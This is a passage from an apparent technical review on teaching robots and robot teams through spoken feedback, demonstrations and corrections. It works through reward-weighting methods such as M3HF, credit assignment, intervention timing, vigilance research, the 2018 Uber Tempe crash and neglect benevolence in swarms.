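Another approach is to change the words to suit the robot. *VLA Grounder* (2026) trains a separate policy that uses the scene to rewrite a person's instruction into a command that the robot's VLA handles better. For example, it might change "the survivor's bag" to "the red backpack". This avoids retraining the VLA, which has billions of parameters.

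All of this assumes that the VLA uses the words, which isn't always true. *LangForce* (2026) compares a VLA trained with instructions to one trained without them. Across 24 simulated household tasks, the first succeeded 47.8% of the time and the second 44.6%. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the task could usually be identified from the images alone. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) traces the problem to the training data, where a recording has many images but only one sentence, so a network can learn to predict movements from the images and ignore the sentence.

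A robot that ignores its instructions could pass its tests and still be impossible to coach. A supervisor could check for this by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same. If the robot does the same thing either way, spoken feedback that works by choosing better instructions will have little effect.

### When a misread sentence becomes a wrong lesson

If a robot mishears feedback that it learns from, the mistake may do no visible harm until much later, when nobody remembers the remark that caused it. A misheard command is often noticed at once because the robot goes the wrong way.

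The systems differ in how soon a person could notice a misunderstanding. The robot in *Yell At Your Robot* acts on each sentence immediately, so the supervisor can see whether it understood, but a misheard sentence still goes into the training data unless someone removes it. In OLAF, the person doesn't see the LLM's replacement movement before it enters the recording, and one bad choice affects every action in the seconds before the person stopped the robot. ECLAIR has to distinguish "right" as a direction from "right" as approval.

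QuickLAP checks the words against the physical correction and the scene. When one participant said "coin" instead of "cone", the LLM still chose the correct feature because the scene contained a cone and no coin. Another participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it, and the combined update avoided the error that learning from the steering alone would probably have caused. These are single incidents, and Abi Nader and colleagues say they have not formally tested how QuickLAP handles contradictory input.

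The method also depends on the LLM reporting low confidence when it may be wrong. If the LLM had confidently marked the wall instead of the barrel in the tunnel example, the wall weight would have risen by 1.8 and the barrel weight by 0.01. The robot would then have learned less about barrels than if the supervisor had said nothing.

*A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making* (Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) puts the interpretation of language in a separate layer. An LLM turns spoken reports into numbers that make some actions more attractive and forbid others. The part of the system that chooses actions receives only these numbers. If the robot drives into a hazard, an engineer can check whether the LLM misread the report or the robot made a bad decision with correct information. These two errors are hard to tell apart when a policy takes in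 the sentence directly.

They tested the layer on reports in which speakers correct their own mistakes, such as naming a bank and then saying they meant the bakery. The LLM extracted the right information 91% to 100% of the time, compared with 20% to 36% for software that matched fixed patterns. Pattern matching is a weak baseline for sentences like these, and the search-and-rescue tests were simulations. But people under stress correct themselves mid-sentence, and a system that learned from the first half of the sentence would learn the wrong information.

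Sometimes it is safest not to intervene. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) trains a policy to give a VLA new instructions while it works, and measures how much better the robot performs with them than with the original request alone. It then uses conformal prediction, the method KnowNo uses to decide when to ask for help, to keep the policy from intervening unnecessarily in unfamiliar situations. A system could likewise hold back a lesson from a supervisor's feedback when the scene is too different from those it knows.

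A system could also tell the supervisor what it is about to learn. This would be simple with QuickLAP, where the whole lesson is a short list of changed weights. The message could read, "I'll keep further from barrels. Nothing else changes." It would be harder with OLAF, although the software could replay the altered movement on a screen. The supervisor would need a few seconds to check each lesson, and could do so after the mission, when no robot is waiting for help.

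## How does one person's feedback teach a whole team?

QuickLAP, OLAF and ECLAIR each teach only one robot, so it is always clear which robot a remark is for. If a supervisor tells a search team, "You two keep searching the same rooms," one or both robots could change their behaviour. If both learn to stay well away from each other, the rooms between them may go unsearched.

### What a team adds

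Credit assignment means working out which robot, and which of its actions, produced a result or prompted a remark. Suppose robot 1 clears a path, robot 2 drives through and finds a survivor, and robot 3 sits in a corner. If the whole team earns 10 points, training makes all three behaviours more likely, including sitting in the corner. Over thousands of missions these errors cancel out, because sitting in corners doesn't go with higher scores. But a supervisor may make only a handful of remarks, too few for the errors to cancel.

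The other difficulty is that teaching one robot changes the conditions for the rest. Suppose robots A and B often reach the same fork, and B earns 10 points if it enters a tunnel that A hasn't taken. A goes left 90% of the time, so B has learned to go right and earns 9 points on average. Feedback then changes A's policy so that it goes left only 20% of the time. B's average falls to 2 points, although B is behaving as before. Its best choice is now to go left, but that may soon be wrong too if A is still learning. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* (Mattson, 2026) lists it with cooperation and decentralised control as reasons teams need different teaching methods from single robots.

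### M3HF: comments between rounds of training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, describe a system that turns a person's comments into rewards for particular members of a team. They tested it mainly in Overcooked, a simulated cooking game in which three agents chop vegetables, put them on one plate and deliver the salad. The agents move around a small grid, and each sees only the area near it. The team earns 10 points for each vegetable it chops and 200 for a correct salad, and loses 0.1 points per time step. It also loses points for a wrong delivery, though the paper gives the penalty as 50 in one place and 5 in another.

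Training has up to five rounds of about 5,000 games each, and the person comments at most five times. In each round:

1. The agents train, then stop while the software records them playing with their current policies.
2. A person watches the recording and comments in ordinary language.
3. An LLM (GPT-4o) splits the comment into instructions for particular agents and instructions for everyone.
4. For each agent, the LLM chooses a reward template and fills in the details.
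5. The software adds the new reward function to that agent's pool, and training resumes on a weighted sum of everything in the pool.

The pause means that the person is judging policies that stay still, which avoids the problem of interrupting a team while it learns. In symbols, the LLM, M, is used twice:

uᵢ, u_all = M(u, N)

R_new = M(F, uᵢ, u_all, e)

Here u is the comment, N is the number of agents, uᵢ is the part for agent i, and u_all is the part for everyone. F is the set of templates, and e is the list of things in the game, such as the onion and the plates. One template rewards an agent for being close to something, another for taking a certain action, and another for getting an object into a certain state, such as chopped. Others penalise wasted time or energy. Agent i then trains on

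R̂ᵢ = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

where R₁ is the original reward, the later terms come from comments, and each w is a weight.

The person still does the hardest part of the credit assignment, identifying the agent responsible. The LLM that divides up the comment receives the text, the number of agents and the colour of each chef, but not the recording. It can send "The red chef should get the onion" to one agent, but if the person says "Stop crowding the cutting board", it can't tell who was crowding it and must send the comment to everyone or guess.

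The paper numbers its robots inconsistently. The LLM's instructions describe agents 1, 2 and 3 as the green, rose and blue chefs, but the sample answer in those instructions starts with agent 0. In the paper's example, agent 1 is the red chef rather than the green one. These may just be slips in the write-up, but in a working system either one could send a lesson to the wrong robot.

### One comment, worked through

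For "the red chef should get the onion", the LLM would choose the distance template:

R_new = −(distance from the red chef to the onion)

The red chef now gets a reward of −4 when it is four squares from the onion and −3 when it is three squares away, so moving closer increases its reward.

The new function starts with a weight of 1/M, where M is the number of functions in the pool, including the new one. Older functions lose weight according to their age:

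wₘ ← wₘ × α^(M − m)

Here m is the function's place in the pool, with the oldest first, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The software then divides every weight by the total, so that they add up to 1. After the agents have trained with these weights, it checks whether their score on the original reward has risen, and adjusts the newest weight:

w_M ← w_M + β if the score rose

w_M ← max(0, w_M − β) if it did not

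Wang and colleagues don't give values for α and β. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, chosen here only to illustrate the method, the first comment changes the red chef's weights like this:

| Step | Original reward | "Get the onion" |
|---|---|---|
| The new function joins the pool | 1 | 0.5 |
| The older function decays | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Divide by the total, 1.4 | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| After training, if the score rose | 0.643 | 0.457 |
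| After training, if it did not | 0.643 | 0.257 |

A function's weight is a poor guide to its influence. A correct salad earns the red chef 0.643 × 200, or about 129 points. But the distance penalty applies at every step, so if the chef averages three squares from the onion, it loses 0.357 × 3 × 200, or about 214 points, over a 200-step game, before discounting. The penalty also continues after the onion reaches the cutting board, so the chef loses points for walking away to fetch a plate. A reward for picking up the onion would fit the remark better.

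### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tested M3HF in three kitchens with two recipes, training three separate teams for each experiment, each with a different random seed. In every case, M3HF beat the other methods, including IPPO, a standard method in which each agent learns separately. M3HF uses IPPO for its own training.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These results come from a partitioned kitchen, where agents on opposite sides must pass items to each other to make a three-vegetable salad. A game without mistakes would earn just under 230 points.

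| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| One round of feedback, at the start | 43.1 ± 10.3 |
| Raw comments, without parsing | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
| LLM parsing, without weight adjustment | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
| Full method | 102.7 ± 10.8 |

Both parsing and weight adjustment seem to help. The comparison with a single round of feedback doesn't show whether spreading the same number of comments over time would help, because the single-round team received less feedback, and received it before the robots had learned much worth commenting on.

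Another table in the paper lists M3HF's score for the same kitchen and recipe as 164.8 ± 1.2, with no explanation for the difference. The higher score comes from iteration 400 of a planned 1,000, while the tables with 102.7 don't list an iteration. The lower figure could be an average that includes the agents' poor early games, or it could come from separate runs with different comments. Until that is clear, 102.7 is useful for comparing versions of M3HF but not for judging how well the team ended up playing. Both figures are far above IPPO's 27.4 after all 1,000 iterations.

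In another test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that can interpret video, replaced the person and processed the same recordings at one frame per second. The person had pointed out that the agents were using the wrong ingredients and not chopping and mixing them before serving. The model gave vague advice such as "improve coordination", which is hard to turn into a reward and didn't help much. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better.

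M3HF also did better than the baselines on most measures in a simulated five-a-side football game, where a person watched about a minute of play before commenting. But Wang and colleagues don't report how many people gave feedback in any of the experiments or how much experience they had, so we can't tell from the results how well M3HF works for different supervisors.

### Does bad feedback lose its influence?

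Wang and colleagues claim that the benefits of useful comments build up over time, while bad comments do only limited harm. They tested this by falsely telling the agents after every round that they had made the salads successfully and had nothing to improve. The team's final performance was only slightly below IPPO's.

This test was easy to pass. The false comment contained no instruction, so the LLM had little to turn into a harmful reward. IPPO's score in this kitchen was also already so low that it couldn't drop much. A harder test would start with a team that plays well and have a person tell two chefs to fetch the same onion.

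The weight rule itself doesn't remove bad comments quickly unless β is large. With the illustrative values above, suppose the supervisor makes three bad comments to one agent, and the score fails to rise each time:

| Training after | Original reward | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | | |
| Comment 2 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | |
| Comment 3 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

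By the third round, bad comments make up almost two-thirds of the total weight. As written, the decay rule also applies to the original reward, which decays fastest because it is the oldest function in the pool. The performance check adjusts each comment's weight only once, while that comment is the newest. If β were 0.4, a bad comment's weight would drop to zero after one round, but so would a good comment's if the agents happened to have a poor round of training. Whatever the value of β, the agents have to train on a bad comment for thousands of games before the check can reduce its weight.

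The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee:

final score − starting score ≥ (sum of the gains from helpful comments) − (δ − ε)

Here ε allows for training that falls slightly short of the best policy, and δ is the largest loss that bad feedback can cause. The proof does give a limit for δ, but it is enormous. For a first comment it comes to

δ ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × 1/3 × D

where γ is the discount factor and D is the largest gap between the original reward and the comment's reward at any one step. With the experiments' γ of 0.99 and a D of about 200 for the step when a salad is delivered, the limit is about 13,000 points. A perfect game earns less than 230, so the guarantee is compatible with the team losing everything it has learned.

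The proof also assumes that the software measures each change in score accurately. With noisy scores, a bad comment can gain weight by luck. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make a more explicit assumption about how much feedback is bad. They study learning from a fixed set of recordings, where people's preferences include a separate label for each agent and someone may have corrupted a certain fraction of the examples. Their theory covers preference labels, not spoken or written comments.

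### When a good comment lowers the score

The weight rule rates every comment by its effect on the original reward. That works for "The red chef should get the onion", which is advice about how to score more. But a supervisor may also comment because something is missing from the original reward.

Suppose a search team earns 10 points for each object it finds, and the supervisor says, "Keep away from the cracked wall." The robots obey and find eight objects instead of nine. Their score drops from 90 to 80, so the software cuts the comment's weight from 0.357 to 0.257, even though the supervisor was right. The weight would fall even if the robots still found all nine, because the rule requires the score to rise. A comment such as "Go more quietly near survivors" would therefore lose influence even if following it didn't lower the score. The rule that protects the team from bad advice also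 weakens good advice about safety, and tuning α or β can't make it distinguish between them.

One way around this is to keep safety remarks out of the pool and give them a fixed weight, or treat them as limits the robots may not cross. Some of the M3HF researchers had already worked on using LLMs to turn written constraints into cost signals for a team. Someone would still have to decide which remarks are about safety, and an LLM could get that wrong.

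Judging comments by the team's score also brings back the credit assignment problem. Suppose the person gives the red chef good advice and the blue chef bad advice in the same round. If the good advice helps more than the bad advice hurts, the shared score rises and both comments gain weight. M3HF can direct each comment to the right agent, but the shared score doesn't show which comment improved the result. Giving feedback to only one agent per round would make the cause clearer, but with only five rounds, each agent would get little feedback.

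### Using an LLM to divide the credit

Software could identify the right robot from a record of what happened, so the supervisor wouldn't have to name it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models, describes several related methods, though they divide up a team's result rather than a supervisor's remark. In LLM-MCA, an LLM reads the full history of all the agents and writes an assessment of what each one contributed. In QLLM, an LLM writes a program that calculates each agent's share. M-GRPO compares teams with different members and gives an agent credit if teams do better with it than without it.

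*LangMARL* (2026) uses language throughout. During training, a central LLM sees everything that happened and writes separate feedback for each agent, which the system uses to revise that agent's written policy. After training, each agent acts alone. The agents are LLMs rather than robots, but the same method could help a robot team learn from a remark like "Somebody missed the last room". The supervisor would point out the mistake, and the LLM could search the robots' records for the one responsible. This would depend on accurate records, and a confident but wrong explanation could lead the system to correct the wrong robot.

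### An LLM in the supervisor's place

M3HF changes the reward and lets the agents learn how to earn it. In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, Siedler and Gemp (2025) instead use a method that takes over the agents' actions. They simulated three planes fighting a wildfire, and present the work as a step towards the language-enabled framework that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024. No person gave the guidance. In one version, a fixed rule sent planes to their nearest fire. In the other, an LLM imitated a human supervisor and wrote a strategy for putting out all the fires.

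A second LLM, the mediator, turned this guidance into a destination for each plane. Software then steered the plane there for up to 300 time steps, overriding its policy. Training used the actions taken during these takeovers along with the planes' own, so each immediate correction also became feedback for the policy. All three planes shared one policy, so an example from one could teach the others.

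| Guidance | Overall reward | Reward for putting out burning trees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 238 | 1.2 |
| Fixed rule | 376 to 438 | 13.8 to 15.8 |
| Strategy written by an LLM | 331 to 372 | 5.9 to 6.7 |

The ranges cover two mediators, both small LLMs, and each figure is an average over ten trials. According to the abstract, the free-form strategies had a stronger effect than the rule, but the results show the reverse for both mediators and both measures. One likely reason is that going to the nearest fire was already a good plan, since the researchers had changed the reward to come mostly from putting out burning trees. Turning a strategy into directions also gave small LLMs more chances to make mistakes.

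It is unclear how much the planes learned. The mediator typically steered a plane for about 200 of every 300 steps, and it was still steering during the scored runs, so the scores reflect both its steering and any learning. *Yell At Your Robot* separated the two by testing the robot again with nobody helping.

### Teaching one robot at a time

A person can avoid the question of who a lesson is for by controlling one robot and letting the others run themselves. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *R2BC*, call this round-robin behaviour cloning. The person drives robot 1 through the task while its teammates follow their current policies, then drives robot 2, and so on. After a set number of demonstrations, the software updates every robot's policy πᵢ by minimising

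L = Σ ‖πᵢ(o) − a‖²

where o is what robot i observed and a is what the person made it do. Only demonstrations given through robot i count, so credit assignment is automatic. Unlike the independent robots in Fleet-DAgger, these robots have to work together.

The method also deals with some of the non-stationarity. While the person drives one robot, the others keep their policies fixed. When that robot's turn comes again, the person can adapt to what the others have learned since. The teammates' mistakes are useful too. If one blocks a doorway, the person can show how to get past it, and a recording in which every robot acts perfectly has no such example. In four simulated tasks with two or three robots, R2BC matched or beat training on perfectly coordinated demonstrations. The results were unreliable when the teammates stood still or moved at random instead of learning.

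The demonstrators in those simulations were computer programs. For a test on three small wheeled robots, the researchers themselves used a game controller in a simulator to give 240 round-robin demonstrations per task. They gave another 240 while trying to control all the robots at once with two controllers, which often meant concentrating on only one or two. At pushing a block, the robots scored 5.9 times as high after round-robin teaching as after simultaneous teaching (p = 0.013). At driving to assigned places, they scored 3.25 times as high, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.077). Each comparison used five starting positions.

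The second result was clearer when the person could take over one stuck robot for three seconds. When both methods had this help, R2BC scored 3.9 times as high as the other method (p = 0.009). The takeovers corrected the robots but did not train them further.

### Adding trial and error

Robots that only copy a person can rarely do better than the person. Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use R2BC as a starting point for reinforcement learning. At each step of training, every robot has two possible actions, one from its imitation policy and one from a new policy that is still learning. Networks called critics estimate how well the whole team will do with each combination. For two robots, the estimates might be:

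| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Estimated team score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 5 |
| New | Imitation | 8 |
| Imitation | New | 4 |
| New | New | 7 |

Robot 1's new action adds 3 points and robot 2's takes away 1, so the best choice is for robot 1 to try something new while robot 2 keeps copying the person. Comparing rows where only one robot acts differently shows how much that robot's action contributes, which is called credit assignment. Checking every combination takes more computation as the team grows, because two robots have four combinations, three have eight, and 20 have more than a million. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking only some combinations in large teams.

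Comparing mixed combinations made a real difference in only one of four simulated tasks, where three agents pushed a package. The team scored 21.3 with mixing. Without it, the team scored 15.3, about the same as the imitation policies alone. Mixing didn't matter in a task where three agents lifted a package on a beam, probably because the agents tended to be right or wrong together. The trained team succeeded at that task 42% of the time, compared with 29% for the imitation policies and 37% for the program they imitated.

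One of the researchers also gave 24 demonstrations of a task in which two connected agents carry a ball through a narrow corridor. Only 13 reached the goal. Policies trained on these demonstrations scored −143, where the worst possible score was −200, and reinforcement learning raised this to −88. A few flawed demonstrations were therefore enough to give reinforcement learning a starting point. But the method needs a known team reward, so somebody must first specify what the team should achieve.

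### Teaching teammates to expect each other

In *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a person chose when to switch between robots. The robots played hide-and-seek against faster opponents, so chasing the nearest one usually failed. An expert watched the seekers, selected one that needed help and clicked where it should go. The rest followed a simple built-in rule until the expert selected them.

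In simulation, 40 minutes of this guidance raised the success rate of three seekers against three hiders from 36% to 84%. Ten minutes of guidance produced about half as much improvement as 40 minutes in the two settings where the researchers varied the time.

Whether the person's clicks helped depended on what the robots had already learned to predict. A policy trained only to predict a robot's own future position won 81% of games with four robots on each side, and further training on the person's guidance left that rate unchanged. When the policy had first learned to predict what the whole team would do, the same guidance brought it to 94%. Apparently, a robot can make better use of an example of teamwork if it can already partly predict what its teammates will do next.

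A repeat of the experiment used real wheeled robots and 45 minutes of guidance. In games with three robots on each side, the seekers won 16 of 20, compared with 11 of 20 when they used the built-in rule, though the difference could partly be luck. The winning teams also mixed robots that had learned from the person with robots that had not.

### People, robots and words

| Method | Who taught the team | Robots | Language |
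|---|---|---|---|
| M3HF | People, number not reported | Simulated | Yes |
| Siedler and Gemp | A fixed rule or an LLM | Simulated | Yes, but written by software |
| R2BC | Programs; the researchers for the real robots | Simulated and real | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Programs; one researcher for one task | Simulated | No |
| Ji and colleagues | An expert | Simulated and real | No |

None of these studies had a person teach a team of real robots through language. The closest approach might be to combine two of the methods, with the supervisor briefly driving one robot while explaining the lesson. As with QuickLAP, the supervisor would use movement to show what to do and words to explain why. Driving the robot would also make clear which robot the lesson was for, and the reason might apply to its teammates too.

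Ji and colleagues say language could be added to their system. Mattson plans to teach a team by combining demonstrations, corrections and preferences, and to run trials with human participants. Those trials could measure how much effort this kind of teaching takes for people who didn't build the system, which the existing studies leave out.

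## When is there still time to intervene?

Feedback can wait until a mission is over, but a correction is useful only if it takes effect before the robot does any harm. The supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and express the order, and then the system has to carry it out. An intervention works only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(express) + t(carry out) < t(harm)

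where t(harm) is the time left when the problem first becomes visible.

### Adding up the seconds

Suppose a search robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second towards a hole 6 metres away, so it will reach the hole in 4 seconds. The supervisor needs 2 seconds to notice the hole and 2 seconds to say "Robot two, stop", and the software needs 1 second to process the order. That adds up to 5 seconds, even without counting the time the supervisor needs to understand the situation and decide what to do, so the robot falls in before the order reaches it.

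A stop button may be fast enough. The distance the robot covers before it stops is

d = vT + v²/(2b)

where v is its speed, T is the delay before it brakes, and b is how hard it brakes. If pressing the button takes half a second and the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.5 × 2.5 + 0.75 = 4.5 metres and stops with 1.5 metres to spare. With the spoken order it would need 8.25 metres.

Both calculations assume the supervisor is already looking at this robot. A supervisor who checks five robots in turn, for three seconds each, returns to each one every 15 seconds. To press the button in time, they must be looking at the right robot within a second of the hole coming into view, which would happen at best 4 times in 15. Unnoticed problems also caused most of the delay in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, although those drones needed new plans and were not about to crash.

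Misheard orders add more time. Ameri and colleagues' voice system had a 70% success rate. If its errors were independent, a supervisor would need three attempts to have a 97% chance of being understood. At five seconds per attempt, including the time to notice each mistake, three attempts would take 15 seconds.

| Time before harm | Example | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 seconds | A survivor crawls out in front of a robot | Automatic braking |
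| 3 to 15 seconds | A robot is driving towards a hole | A stop button, with automatic braking in case nobody presses it |
| 15 seconds to a few minutes | A robot is heading for a corridor with a cracked roof | A spoken correction |
| Longer | Two robots are searching the same rooms | A spoken command, or feedback |

The boundaries depend on the numbers in this example, and would shift with a faster robot or a slower connection.

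### Watching for something that rarely happens

The time a person needs to notice a problem also changes during a shift. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. According to Noyes, the operators worked eight-hour shifts, and Mackworth observed that they began to miss many targets after a fairly short time.

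Mackworth imitated the job with a clock. People watched a pointer move around a plain white surface, one step per second, and reported each time it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

People missed more signals the longer they watched. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for two hours without making mistakes. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of later research, describes a study in which people also responded more slowly over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. A slow response can be as bad as a missed signal if only four seconds are left to intervene.

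Mackworth found that shorter working periods, breaks and feedback on performance helped people stay attentive, as did amphetamines in the short term. A supervisor's job is more varied than watching a clock, so their attention may not decline in the same way. But the failures they are looking for may be much rarer than 12 in 20 minutes, and rarity makes monitoring harder.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

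On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

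| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicted no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
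| 1.2 | Predicted a collision, but held back the brakes for one second without an alert | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took control | Turned the wheel |

The software repeatedly failed to predict the pedestrian's path because it discarded her earlier movements each time it reclassified her. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause in case false alarms made the car brake or swerve violently. The car travelled about 19 metres during the pause, which gave the operator a chance to take over, but she got no signal that it had begun.

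The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use. Earlier in the trip, the operator had taken control three seconds after a different alert. Reacting at that speed and braking as hard as the road allowed, she would have needed a warning about four seconds before impact to stop in time. One takeover gives only a rough estimate of how long people need, but 0.2 seconds is so far short of four that a more exact estimate would hardly matter.

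An attentive operator would not have needed the alert. The NTSB calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond. But this operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The car had a camera facing her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

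The NTSB links her distraction to automation complacency, which means monitoring a machine poorly, usually because it seldom fails. The research it reviewed found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Making a robot more reliable may therefore make its supervisor less attentive, so the team as a whole may not become safer.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Visual Expert, a specialist website, calls this surprising because the NTSB also accepts that people are very poor at monitoring automation. The objection has some merit, although the operator was watching videos, which goes well beyond an ordinary lapse of attention. Whoever deserves the blame, Uber's design relied on one person staying alert for failures that rarely happened.

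The car also had automatic emergency braking from its manufacturer, Volvo. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise one system over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 cases and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy. A standard version of the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. So 1.4 seconds could be enough time for an automatic brake, though it was too short for a person who was looking away.

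After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking switched on and gradually removed the one-second pause. It went back to two operators and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that its new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact, though Uber had already studied that crash.

The supervisor of a robot search team has more time to intervene than someone supervising a car at 44 mph, because the robots move much more slowly. But the supervisor has several robots to watch and may be working over a slow radio link.

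### What experienced users of software agents do

People who supervise software seem to change how they watch as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions between people and AI agents, many of them in Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software. The user can approve each action beforehand, or let the tool work and interrupt when something looks wrong.

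New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that they grant it more freedom as they gain experience. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work and lasts a median of about 45 seconds.

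The Decoder plays down this rise in interventions in a heading, while Latent Space calls it almost a doubling. Both descriptions are fair because the rate rose by 80%, which was only four percentage points. Even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

These users are moving from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring and interrupting when needed ("on the loop"). A person who approves every action can refuse a bad one and so has less reason to interrupt, which is why we would expect some increase in interruptions once approvals stop. Similarly, fewer approvals in a robot team do not prove that the supervisor has become complacent. A designer would also have to look at how often the supervisor steps in and whether those interventions help.

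The interruption rates don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, because they don't measure which mistakes people caught or missed. Experience alone may also not explain the difference between the groups, since people who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions may be more skilled from the start or give it harder tasks.

The figures are even weaker evidence of how quickly a robot supervisor can react. A user can often undo a bad edit to a program, but a robot that has driven into a hole is stuck. The robot in the earlier example would travel 67 metres in 45 seconds.

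### Orders that come too early

With a swarm, a supervisor can also intervene too soon. The robots follow simple local rules and react to their neighbours, so they need time to settle after each order. Leaving a swarm alone for a while after an order can improve the result, an effect called neglect benevolence.

Suppose three robots stand in a row and the supervisor orders them to head north. Each robot's estimate of north is off by a different amount. Every two seconds, each robot changes its heading to the average of its own and those of the robots next to it. The two at the ends can sense only the one in the middle.

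| Seconds after the order | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40° east | 40° west | North | 80° |
| 2 | North | North | 20° west | 20° |
| 4 | North | 7° west | 10° west | 10° |
| 6 | 3° west | 6° west | 8° west | 5° |

After six seconds, the robots are moving together, slightly west of north. But if the supervisor sees them spreading out after one second and gives another order, each robot will misjudge the new direction too, and they may be just as far apart as before. A supervisor who keeps correcting them could scatter the swarm, even if every order is sensible.

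In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied a swarm of 40 simulated robots that used this kind of averaging. Twenty-one people guided the swarm around a 100-metre square containing 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found little. Everyone tried the task with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where each robot would be.

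| | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With a delay, people waited to see what each order did before giving the next, and connectivity was higher, meaning the links between neighbouring robots held the swarm together better. Walker and colleagues count this as evidence of neglect benevolence. But people found fewer targets with the delay. The delay itself also made the swarm harder to control, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from any benefit of waiting.

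The stronger case comes from *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014), which proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and developed an algorithm for finding the best time to give an order.

The best time to intervene may not be right away, even with only one robot. Suppose a robot's speed in metres per second is always a tenth of its distance from its goal, so it slows down as it gets closer. It has just set off for a point 10 metres away when the supervisor decides it should stop at 6 metres.

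| When the supervisor gives the new order | When the robot is within 10 cm of the new goal |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 41 seconds |
| After 9 seconds | About 9 seconds |
| After 25 seconds | 60 seconds |

An immediate order slows the robot down because the new goal is closer than the old one. After nine seconds, the robot is already in roughly the right place from heading towards the old goal, but after 25 seconds it has gone too far and has to come back. A better controller would avoid the problem for one robot. In a swarm, each robot's movement also depends on its neighbours, so the best moment to intervene is harder to predict. Thome (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, demonstrated this effect of timing with small wheeled robots that were forming a square when a second order told them to form a line.

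Calculating the best moment to give an order means working out how long the swarm would take to settle if the order came at each of many different times. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests a rougher estimate based partly on the time since the last order. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people learned to approximate the best timing, and that a display showing the robots' progress towards agreement could help.

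Supervisors should still make emergency stops without delay. If the swarm needs six seconds to settle and will reach a hole in four, the supervisor should stop it and correct its direction afterwards.

### Ways to gain time

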